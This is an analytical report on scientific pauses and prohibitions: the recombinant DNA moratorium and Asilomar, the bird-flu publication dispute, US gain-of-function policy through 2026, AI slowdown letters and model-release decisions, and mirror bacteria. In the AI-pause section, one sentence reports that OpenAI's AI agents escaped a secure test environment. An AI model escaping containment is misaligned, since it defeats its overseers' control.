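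Boyer described the first results at a conference in June 1973, and its chairs asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up an expert panel, which Berg led. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of the scientists now asking for plasmids were planning the tumour virus experiment that Berg had abandoned.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter published in Science on July 26, 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other self-copying DNA. They asked only that scientists think carefully before splicing other animal DNA into bacteria, so experiments like the one with frog DNA could continue.

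The signatories admitted that their concern was about potential, not demonstrated, risks. They wanted the pause to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or had adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to form an advisory committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

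The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium the first in the history of science. Many scientists protested, but it says the moratorium was "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no violation became known.

### Matching containment to risk

About 140 researchers met at Asilomar for three and a half days in February 1975. *Trust in Science* quotes the French participant Philippe Kourilsky, who asked how anyone could find out how dangerous the experiments were without doing some of them. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but now thought that everyone should get on with their work. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) reports that Watson heckled the meeting, shouting that they couldn't even measure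 the risks.

Participants at the Asilomar conference estimated the risks roughly, set precautions to match, and planned to revise both as they learned more. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment (barriers that keep a hazardous agent from spreading) and a further class of experiments that nobody should do yet.

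| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Splicing DNA between bacteria that exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Splicing DNA between bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, negative air pressure, microbes that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
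| High | Modifying an organism that could then cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested microbes |
| Too high for existing containment | Cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, or genes for toxins | None adequate, so the work should wait |

The most original precaution was to use bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Physical barriers can fail when people make mistakes, but an escape of these bacteria would matter much less. Berg and colleagues expected such strains to make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude", though geneticists were still building them when the meeting ended.

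The 1974 letter allowed the pause to end once scientists either understood the hazards better or could contain them better. The scientists at Asilomar chose containment, so most of the research could resume before anyone knew how hazardous it was. They still knew little about how long laboratory bacteria survived outside the laboratory, and even less about whether added DNA would help or hinder them.

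### Rules, a city council and a race for insulin

In the summer of 1976 the NIH published guidelines that turned the Asilomar scheme into conditions for its grants. At a public hearing beforehand, Yi recounts, some critics said too little was known about the risks, some pointed out that the rules would not cover privately funded research, and some wanted more public representation. The bacterial geneticist Roy Curtiss warned that scientists who did these experiments might seem to have a stake in the rules they were writing. The NIH largely kept to the experts' recommendations.

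Public opposition was strongest in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard University planned a laboratory for moderate-risk work. In July 1976, after heated hearings, the city council voted for its own moratorium on the riskier experiments. It appointed a board of local residents, none of them molecular biologists, which after several months of study recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with some extra safeguards. In early 1977 the city made these requirements law for every laboratory in the city, regardless of who funded the work.

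Laboratories did not always comply with the rules. At UCSF, where scientists were racing to clone the insulin gene, the postdoctoral researcher Axel Ullrich began using a plasmid in January 1977 that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. The group discovered the mistake on February 4, but kept working with the resulting bacteria for about a month and later destroyed them. The breach became public only after a rumour reached a reporter. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that among the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

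The guidelines required a laboratory of the highest containment grade for cloning the natural human insulin gene. Boyer's new company, Genentech, lawfully avoided this requirement by having chemists build a synthetic gene. The rules addressed the danger that fragments of natural DNA might carry unknown viruses, and a synthetic gene carried none. By September 1978, Genentech's bacteria were making human insulin.

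Meanwhile, biologists were gathering the evidence they had lacked at Asilomar. In British tests, volunteers swallowed K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and it died out in their guts within days. At a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. A team led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH then tested the risk directly. Under the strictest containment, they put the genome of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. Bacteria carrying a single complete copy of the genome did not infect the mice. Containment had broken Kourilsky's circle by allowing the team to run the type of experiment that Berg and colleagues had asked everyone to defer in 1974.

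Researchers had also found that animal genes contain introns, stretches of DNA that a cell has to cut out of the gene's message before it can make the protein. Bacteria lack the machinery to do this, so they were unlikely to make anything harmful from random pieces of animal DNA. This reasoning didn't cover artificial genes or the intron-free copies that the insulin teams used, but scientists had chosen those pieces of DNA deliberately. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in late 1978, and by the early 1980s most recombinant DNA experiments needed no advance approval.

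### Why the pause held

People usually say the pause succeeded because few laboratories could do the research, one agency paid for most of it, the pause was short, and everyone knew how it would end. Some of these explanations are better supported than others.

The small number of laboratories helped the pause hold. Clark says that only a handful in the world could do the experiments. They also relied on one another for materials. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of the enzyme that cut the DNA, and Cohen had the most useful plasmid. Both men signed the letter requesting the pause, so a scientist who wanted to ignore it might have had to ask a signatory for materials. This advantage was temporary, because splicing had become so easy that, without an agreement, the number of laboratories would soon have grown.

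NIH funding only partly explains why scientists accepted the restrictions. The agency did not order the pause, and scientists observed it even in countries where the NIH paid for little of their research. Funding mattered more after 1976, when a university that broke the NIH guidelines could lose its grants. Even then, UCSF broke them and Genentech worked around them.

The halt lasted only seven months for most of the work, which limited what anyone lost by waiting. It also covered few experiments, so the leading laboratories still had plenty to do. Everyone knew that a meeting would take place early in 1975, but the letter did not specify how much evidence would count as a better evaluation of the hazards. The meeting date probably did more to keep people patient than this vague condition for ending the halt did.

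Explanations of why the pause held usually leave out that commercial pressure was still weak. Stanford filed a patent application on the Cohen-Boyer method in November 1974, in the middle of the pause, but few researchers knew of it, and Boyer did not co-found Genentech until April 1976. The known breach at UCSF happened once there was a race for a valuable product, under rules with no fixed end date. One case cannot show whether the race or the open-ended rules mattered more, but both are reasons to worry about a long pause in a competitive industry.

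### Who chose the questions

Asilomar's critics object more to what its organisers left off the agenda than to its safety rules. David Baltimore opened the meeting by excluding the genetic engineering of humans and the military use of gene splicing. The organisers considered inviting the biologist Ethan Signer but did not. He wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the direction of research. Charles Weiner, a historian, and Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies science and democracy, argue that scientists kept control of the technology by treating it as a problem of laboratory safety, on which they were the experts. Yi cites both among the critics who find the meeting too technocratic. An anniversary essay excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that this kind of scientific self-regulation may win public acquiescence for a while but eventually creates distrust.

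The patent strengthens their case. Cobb writes that Berg was horrified to learn of it a few weeks before the meeting, and that self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich quick if the patent had become widely known. Cobb also thinks most participants accepted reform because they feared harsher federal regulation. Mertz, whose experiment had started the controversy, believed that society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery benefited it.

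Defenders of the meeting reply that it needed a narrow agenda to reach an agreement. Baltimore explained the exclusions by saying that human genetic engineering raised questions of value and politics that could obscure the technical discussion of hazards. Berg later argued that scientists earned the public's trust because the people with most to gain from the research had themselves raised the alarm. His argument is persuasive about the 1974 letter, but less so about the meeting, because most participants did not know that a patent was pending.

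A board of Cambridge residents with no stake in the research studied it and accepted nearly the same laboratory rules as the scientists had, so excluding the public had not produced bad safety rules. But the board considered the safety question as the scientists had framed it, so its verdict does not resolve Signer's questions about eugenics and control.

In February 2025, 300 people, including social scientists, activists and artists, attended an anniversary meeting at Asilomar to discuss five themes that ranged from biological weapons to the public's role in biotechnology. Cobb, who attended, says it soon became clear that they could not agree on even one position document for each theme. They instead published 27 separate "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only about a tenth of the participants. One concerned mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image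 molecules. The outcome supports Baltimore's point about breadth, but a meeting can also avoid a hard subject that nobody has excluded. Participants said little about experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, although the organisers had put them forward for discussion and the US had paused funding for some of them from 2014 to 2017.

The safety rules have outlasted the scientific fears behind them. In August 2026 the NIH published a draft policy to replace the guidelines (*Request for Comment*, 2026). The draft keeps the Asilomar principle that oversight should rise with risk, but it covers biohazards in general, including natural pathogens, instead of singling out recombinant DNA. One gap that critics identified in 1976 was privately funded research. The new policy would cover such research at any institution that receives NIH money, but not at companies that receive none. The NIH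 asked for suggestions on how to encourage those companies to comply voluntarily.

### Pauses in AI

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the best-known call for an AI moratorium. Its open letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading developer announced a pause, and Elon Musk, one of the most famous signatories, launched an AI company that same year. Unlike Berg, Boyer and Cohen, most signatories did not control the work they wanted to stop.

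People inside the industry wrote the next prominent letter. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July, has the signatures of 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. It had 1,134 on its first day (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Berg's laboratory had discovered the same pressure in 1973. Their request resembles the 1974 letter's request for a committee and a meeting, but unlike the 1974 signatories, who deferred experiments, they did not agree to stop anything themselves.

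AI companies that agree to slow down face an antitrust obstacle that academic biologists did not. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued in a California federal court. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the rivals illegally agreed to limit competition, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies did not need to wait for one.

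Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, adds that the plaintiffs cite the July letter as an early sign of coordination but do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Their claims are only allegations, but the suit may discourage joint action even if it fails. It targets competitors stopping together, which made the 1974 moratorium more effective than Berg's earlier restraint.

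Anthropic's own slowdown is the kind the plaintiffs accept. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) revealed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. It would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

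This is a delay rather than a moratorium. Amodei calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable" but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. This amounts to a conditional stop, with Anthropic deciding whether the condition has been met. OpenAI came closer to a conditional stop in practice in September, when, Fortune reported, it paused training for a second time after its AI agents escaped from a secure test environment.

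Outsiders cannot easily check what a company gives up by pausing. One commenter on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have moved its computers to later stages of training anyway. Another thought a whistleblower would expose a sham pause. The biologists also relied on trust, but their field was small, and people knew what their rivals were working on.

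Even a sincere delay may achieve little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model implies that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. The 14-day wait would do more if it stayed in force while AI increasingly took over AI research. It would then push back the full automation of that research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would push it back by about two months. Nobody has observed the process being modeled, and Lifland calls the longer estimates highly uncertain. The ranking of these measures is more believable than the numbers, since a rule that slows every round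 of research should delay progress more than a single late start.

Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei's main objection to a pause is that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. The biologists at Asilomar unknowingly faced a similar problem. Cobb notes that members of the Soviet delegation were involved in the secret biological weapons programme their country had recently begun, which the meeting did nothing to slow.

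## Review of experiments on enhanced pathogens

Under the Asilomar scheme, a laboratory took the precautions assigned to its type of experiment. Since 2012, US officials have instead reviewed proposals one at a time for a small group of experiments. These experiments are part of gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. Most such research is uncontroversial, such as engineering bacteria to make human insulin, but the contested experiments could produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Officials adopted case-by-case review after a dispute over publication control, where reviewers decide how much of a finished study other people may read.

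### Two bird-flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted a paper on H5N1 bird flu to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so. Both teams had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people in influenza studies.

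The journals' editors asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, for a security review. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was no precedent for withholding the results of a publicly funded project at that stage. The board had no power to stop publication, but in December 2011 it unanimously recommended that neither paper appear in full, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts. It said the journals could announce that H5N1 was able to adapt to mammals but should leave out the details needed to repeat the work.

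Two months later, a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva led to a call for full publication. The US government then asked the board to reconsider, using revised manuscripts, unpublished data and a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, after further scientific corrections and without any added information that would help someone make a virus both highly lethal and airborne.

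The majority now thought the papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations described did not appear to produce a virus with both of those properties. They also thought the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in the wild, and that other countries might stop cooperating on pandemic preparedness if the United States held back useful results. The six dissenters had the same papers and briefings as the twelve in the majority, but disagreed about what Fouchier's manuscript would enable. They thought the altered viruses looked about as lethal as the original strain, and that surveillance systems were too poorly equipped to use the information soon.

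In *One Study, Two Paths*, Ken Berns, a geneticist on the board, gave a more practical reason for the reversal: "they couldn't make redaction work". Someone would have had to keep the full version and decide which foreign health officials and scientists could see it, and no agency would take on the job. The board's own report lists controlled access to sensitive results as a critical unmet need. So in March 2012 the board had to choose between publishing the details to everyone and withholding them from the people who were supposed to benefit.

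The Dutch government could do more than advise. It treated Fouchier's paper as an export of sensitive technology and required him to get a licence before sending the revised version abroad. It granted the licence, and both papers were published by the end of June 2012.

### Moving the review forward

By the time the board saw the manuscripts, the two teams had already made the viruses, and many people knew roughly how. The board concluded that officials should identify such problems early in a project rather than at publication. Since then, US policy has mostly followed that advice by attaching conditions to research funding.

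Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues had already agreed in January 2012 to a 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The pause ended up lasting a year. As in 1974, the scientists who did the work called for the halt themselves, but this time they defended the work as safe and necessary and wanted time to persuade a worried public.

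In March 2012 the government issued a general policy for dual-use research. It covered federally funded projects that used any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and could reasonably be expected to have one of seven effects, such as making the agent more transmissible. The policy would have identified both bird-flu projects at the proposal stage, but Epstein points out that it set no higher standard for an experiment that might start a pandemic than for one that might cause a local outbreak.

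In February 2013, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) introduced a framework for deciding whether to fund certain H5N1 experiments. A project covered by the framework needed approval from a level above the agency that wanted to fund it, and had to meet seven criteria. The research had to address an important public health question that no safer method could answer. Its safety and security risks had to be manageable, its results had to be shareable, and its funding had to allow proper oversight. Above all, the virus had to be one that natural evolution could produce.

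Epstein calls this last condition the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important. If nature is very unlikely to produce a pathogen, the laboratory that builds it is the only likely source of an outbreak, and research on how to fight it mainly protects people from a risk the research created. The reasoning is sound, but the criterion is hard to apply to the experiments that prompted it. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to learn whether H5N1 could adapt to mammals, and the NSABB valued their work because nobody had known the answer. Without that answer, a reviewer could not have used the criterion to decide whether to allow the experiments.

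In 2014 the leading US government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax bacteria that should have been inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with H5N1. None of these lapses involved an engineered pandemic strain, but they showed how often well-run laboratories make mistakes. On October 17 of that year the government went beyond the framework and stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more lethal or more transmissible in mammals through the air. Agency heads could exempt a project only if it was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. The pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy.

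### Rival estimates of an accident

In 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby published an estimate in the journal *mBio* of how likely a laboratory was to start a pandemic, and Fouchier responded in the same journal in 2015. Both sides multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection spreads out of control.

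Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the chance of a laboratory infection from the US record for work with dangerous agents in high-containment laboratories, which had four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year. They took the chance that such an infection would start a pandemic, 5% to 60%, from models of how influenza spreads from one infected person. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 that one laboratory working for a year on a lethal, transmissible influenza virus would start a pandemic. Past pandemics infected roughly a quarter to a third of humanity. With a death rate among the infected of about 1% to 60%, the expected toll came to between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

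Fouchier began with the same four infections and estimated that a pandemic would occur less than once in 33 billion years. He lowered the starting rate because none of the four infections involved a virus, then lowered it again because the Rotterdam laboratory had protections beyond the standard for its containment grade and vaccinated its staff against H5N1. He also made a reduction for antiviral drugs and quarantine, which would make an infected worker less likely to pass the virus on. Each reduction looks reasonable alone, but together they make his estimate three million to thirty million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

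The disagreement is mostly about whether those reductions can be multiplied. Multiplying them assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and the H5N1 contamination of 2014 shows how they might not. Workers who believe they are handling a mild strain have no reason to take antivirals or go into quarantine after a spill, so a single labelling error can defeat several safeguards at once. The correction that Ord and colleagues applied to collider safety applies even more strongly here. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that Fouchier's argument contains a serious flaw, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure is right in that case, the annual risk is about one in ten million, over 3,000 times what Fouchier calculated.

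The higher estimate also has weaknesses. It is based on only four infections, in laboratories that worked with many different agents under varying precautions. Lipsitch and Inglesby also assumed a virus that is both lethal and transmissible between people, but most of the NSABB thought the ferret strains did not combine the two properties even in ferrets. No one can safely test whether a strain adapted to ferrets would spread well in people, but if it would spread poorly, the 5% to 60% range is too high for it.

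Gryphon Scientific, the contractor that the government hired to analyse the risks and benefits during the pause, mostly compared modified strains with natural ones because the data on human error were too limited to estimate absolute probabilities. These comparisons help a reviewer rank two experiments but not decide whether either is acceptable. Unlike the physicists, the biologists had real accident data for half of the calculation, but their estimates still differed more than the physicists' bounds did.

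### From review to prohibition

The pause ended in December 2017, when HHS adopted a framework that extended departmental review from bird flu to any pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. The agency that wanted to fund a proposal, usually NIH, also decided whether to refer it for review. *The Washington Post* reported in 2021 that the review panel had examined only three projects. Outsiders could not tell whether this was because few scientists proposed such work, since the panel met in private and did not name its members. The framework also exempted surveillance and vaccine development.

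COVID-19 made the gaps a political issue. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the next set of rules to the pandemic and to concern about US-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, China. The May 2024 policy combined the dual-use and pandemic rules. It also replaced a short list of pathogens with broad categories, as Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in The New York Times. Inglesby called the policy "a big and important step forward". Epstein noticed that it dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle. Reviewers no longer had to ask whether the pathogen could ever arise without the project, although the project's benefits still had to justify its risks.

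Nobody found out how well the 2024 policy worked. It was to take effect on May 6, 2025, and universities had prepared for it, but on May 5 President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to replace it within 120 days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the order's main provisions required agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China, and in others with inadequate oversight, and to suspend it in the United States until the new policy was ready. When the deadline passed in early September 2025, no policy had appeared, and Reason (2025) reported that month that there were signs NIH was still funding risky work on viruses. The White House approved the replacement on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late, and released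 it on July 28.

### What the 2026 policy prohibits

Earlier rules asked whether a risky experiment was worth funding. U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) makes some experiments ineligible for federal money altogether. It defines dangerous gain-of-function research as work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

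- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms;
- disrupting immunity to the agent or the effect of a vaccine against it;
- making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
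- creating or reconstructing an agent that has been eradicated or is extinct.

To fall under the ban, work must involve an outcome on the list and also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a crop disease that closes export markets.

Research that could potentially lead to one of the seven outcomes is classed as "potential" dangerous research, a category below the banned one, and agencies may fund it after a review. The researcher and a committee at the institution first weigh risks and benefits and write a plan to reduce the risks. A single government-wide body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the funding agency decides. The reviewers mainly check that the work will stay out of the banned category. The risk-reduction plan must change the experiment so that it does, and cannot be used to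 do banned research safely. Benefits still count to some extent, because under a footnote, officials must weigh the development of medical treatments and vaccines against the possible harm.

The policy calls this an "independent third-party review body", although the agencies that fund the research set it up and government officials sit on it alongside outside experts. The body is more open than the 2017 panel. It must disclose its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and publish an annual report on its recommendations. It may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work falls outside the policy, which addresses the old problem of projects that nobody refers for review.

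Researchers who find that their work may have become dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they and their institutions risk losing their current grants and up to five years of federal life sciences funding. Every grant and contract must also state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. This wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover several times its loss from a recipient that knowingly makes a false statement to get money.

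These requirements depend on federal funding. An institution that receives federal life sciences money must report privately funded work of this kind every year, but the policy only encourages it to prevent such work. The policy also only encourages companies that take no federal money to comply, and warns that ignoring it may affect their future eligibility for funding. It acknowledges that stopping all such research would require a new law, and it leaves private research to a working group. A similar policy for AI would have the same limit for companies that do not depend on federal grants.

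Purely computational research is also outside the ban, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. Scientists may use federal money to design a new biological agent with software, and the policy applies once they propose to make it. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead set up a group to monitor research that combines biology and AI. A line drawn at the physical organism is easy to enforce and keeps ordinary modelling free of paperwork. But a design can be copied and sent abroad, and the 2012 dispute was about that kind of information.

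The rules were not yet fully working by late November 2026. The policy's 120-day deadline for agencies to issue guidance to research institutions passed on November 17, though another passage gives departments 180 days. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept every project the agency had flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until the agency set its own requirements. On November 24, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still had the policy under future changes and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. The same list records that NIH issued instructions on November 13 for a companion policy on screening orders of synthetic DNA.

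### The dispute over the ban

Supporters of the 2025 order argue that the research offers too little benefit to justify its risk. When Trump signed the order, the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, said such work "does not protect us from pandemics" and might cause one through an accidental leak. He added that the public could now refuse the risk. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Bhattacharya also stressed enforcement and independent assessment. The record of the 2017 framework supports this case. Three projects were reviewed under it in several years, and if agencies referred too few, the review gave the public little protection. If Lipsitch and Inglesby are even roughly right, an experiment would have to save thousands of lives per laboratory-year to offset its risk.

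That argument covers a few experiments, and critics object that the policy reaches many more. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter controls for over a decade, as saying the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) complained that the boundary between dangerous and potentially dangerous research is ambiguous. The policy's text supports this complaint. Under the policy, work has "the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", but the "substantial risk" that moves a project from review to prohibition is never defined. A researcher who could lose funding for five years has good reason to avoid work anywhere near that undefined threshold. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins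 University, thinks this chilling effect on infectious disease research is intended.

The suspensions of 2025 suggest how restrictions could disrupt research on tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among more than 40 that NIH suspended under the executive order. NIH had flagged 172 more awards for possible suspension. Twelve of the tuberculosis projects were suspended because they might make the bacterium resistant to treatment. According to the group, most of the suspended studies were meant to find the genes behind existing resistance, and some were meant to weaken the bacterium.

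OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces NIH's version, which differs mainly in who made the mistake. In that version, staff at NIH's infectious disease institute listed the projects that could meet the definition, then removed those they judged harmless. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ruled that they had no authority to do so and had the whole list paused. Under a broad definition, much depends on having someone who can quickly clear the harmless cases, and in 2025 NIH took that task away from its specialists before any review body existed to replace them. The 2026 policy creates one. If the policy works as written and clears most tuberculosis research within 90 days, this objection would be much weaker, though the definition's boundary would still be vague.

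### Decisions to release AI models

AI developers also have to decide how much of their finished work to release, and an early case resembled the bird-flu dispute. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the complete model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release gave OpenAI nine months to observe how people used the smaller versions. A scientific journal cannot do the same with a paper, because publishing half of a method doesn't give anyone a weaker virus to test. But by November two graduate students had built their own copy of GPT-2 with about $50,000 worth of computing, so withholding the model, as with H5N1, worked only until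 someone else repeated the work.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried something closer to redaction in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filter removed only about a sixth of the new model's gain. Deleting a method from a paper reliably removes it from that paper, but a model that is good at programming in general can work out much of what its developers left out. Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, after which it could neither withdraw them nor stop anyone from training the missing material back in.

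Anthropic has gone further and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, as Amodei announced in the November essay on pacing. Because Anthropic runs its models on its own computers, it can in principle give access to selected users, log what they do, and cut them off. This is roughly the mechanism for controlled access that the NSABB could not find in 2012. But the company is still author, reviewer and publisher of the same work, and it has commercial reasons both to release a model and to present a delay as caution. No outside board has voted on the hold, and no dissenting minority has published its reasons, as six members of the NSABB did.

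A model also still exists while its release is on hold. Employees can use it and someone may steal it, much as the bird-flu viruses remained in laboratory freezers while the board debated the papers. Readers needed a laboratory and years of training to act on Fouchier's paper. A capable model supplies some of that skill, so reviewers have to ask what an untrained person could do with its help. They can test this before release, which the NSABB could not do with a manuscript, but the model may have abilities that the tests fail to reveal.

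Biology still offers a later point to intervene, because a design has to be made into a physical organism. In June 2026, according to Nextgov, technology leaders and scientists, including Altman and Amodei, asked US lawmakers to require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders and keep records. They warned that AI might weaken the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of most people's reach. A cyberattack has no equivalent physical step, so once a model can write one, the remaining safeguards are control over who uses the model and the defences of the computers under attack.

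## Prohibiting mirror bacteria before they exist

The July 2026 US policy on risky research mostly restricts experiments that laboratories can already do, but it also withholds federal money from creating mirror bacteria or any other mirror organism, which nobody can do yet. A ban on making something that nobody can yet make is a prohibition in advance. A moratorium, such as the one biologists observed in 1974, pauses work that people are doing or could soon start, and they expect to resume it. A prohibition in advance interrupts nobody when it takes effect, so no researchers are waiting to resume work and pressing for an end date. It instead hinders earlier work that might lead to the forbidden thing. Supporters often name a condition for lifting such a prohibition, which can make it read like a moratorium.

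### Why a reversed bacterium might be dangerous

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Both forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but they fit together with different molecules. Life uses almost exclusively one form of its main components, with left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. In a comment for Nature, the biologist Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China writes that mirror-image glucose tastes as sweet as ordinary glucose but provides no calories because the body's enzymes cannot process it (Zhu, 2025).

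Chemists can already make mirror-image proteins and DNA. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of such molecules, and because its parts would fit together, it should function like an ordinary bacterium. A laboratory might eventually make one, but evolution could not, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse every molecule at once.

Scientists had mentioned the dangers since 1992, but the first thorough assessment came in December 2024, when 38 researchers from nine countries published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in Science (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They argued that immune systems might largely fail to notice mirror bacteria, because they recognise invaders by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins did not reliably provoke antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the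 immune system clears them, but mirror bacteria might multiply. The viruses and predators that limit bacteria outdoors might not recognise mirror bacteria either, so mirror bacteria could spread like an invasive species. The researchers could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life," a 2024 paper in *Science*, argued that containment would not solve the problem. Laboratories have accidents, and once somebody had made a mirror bacterium that could not survive outside the lab, removing its safeguards would be comparatively easy. The paper recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not pose extraordinary dangers.

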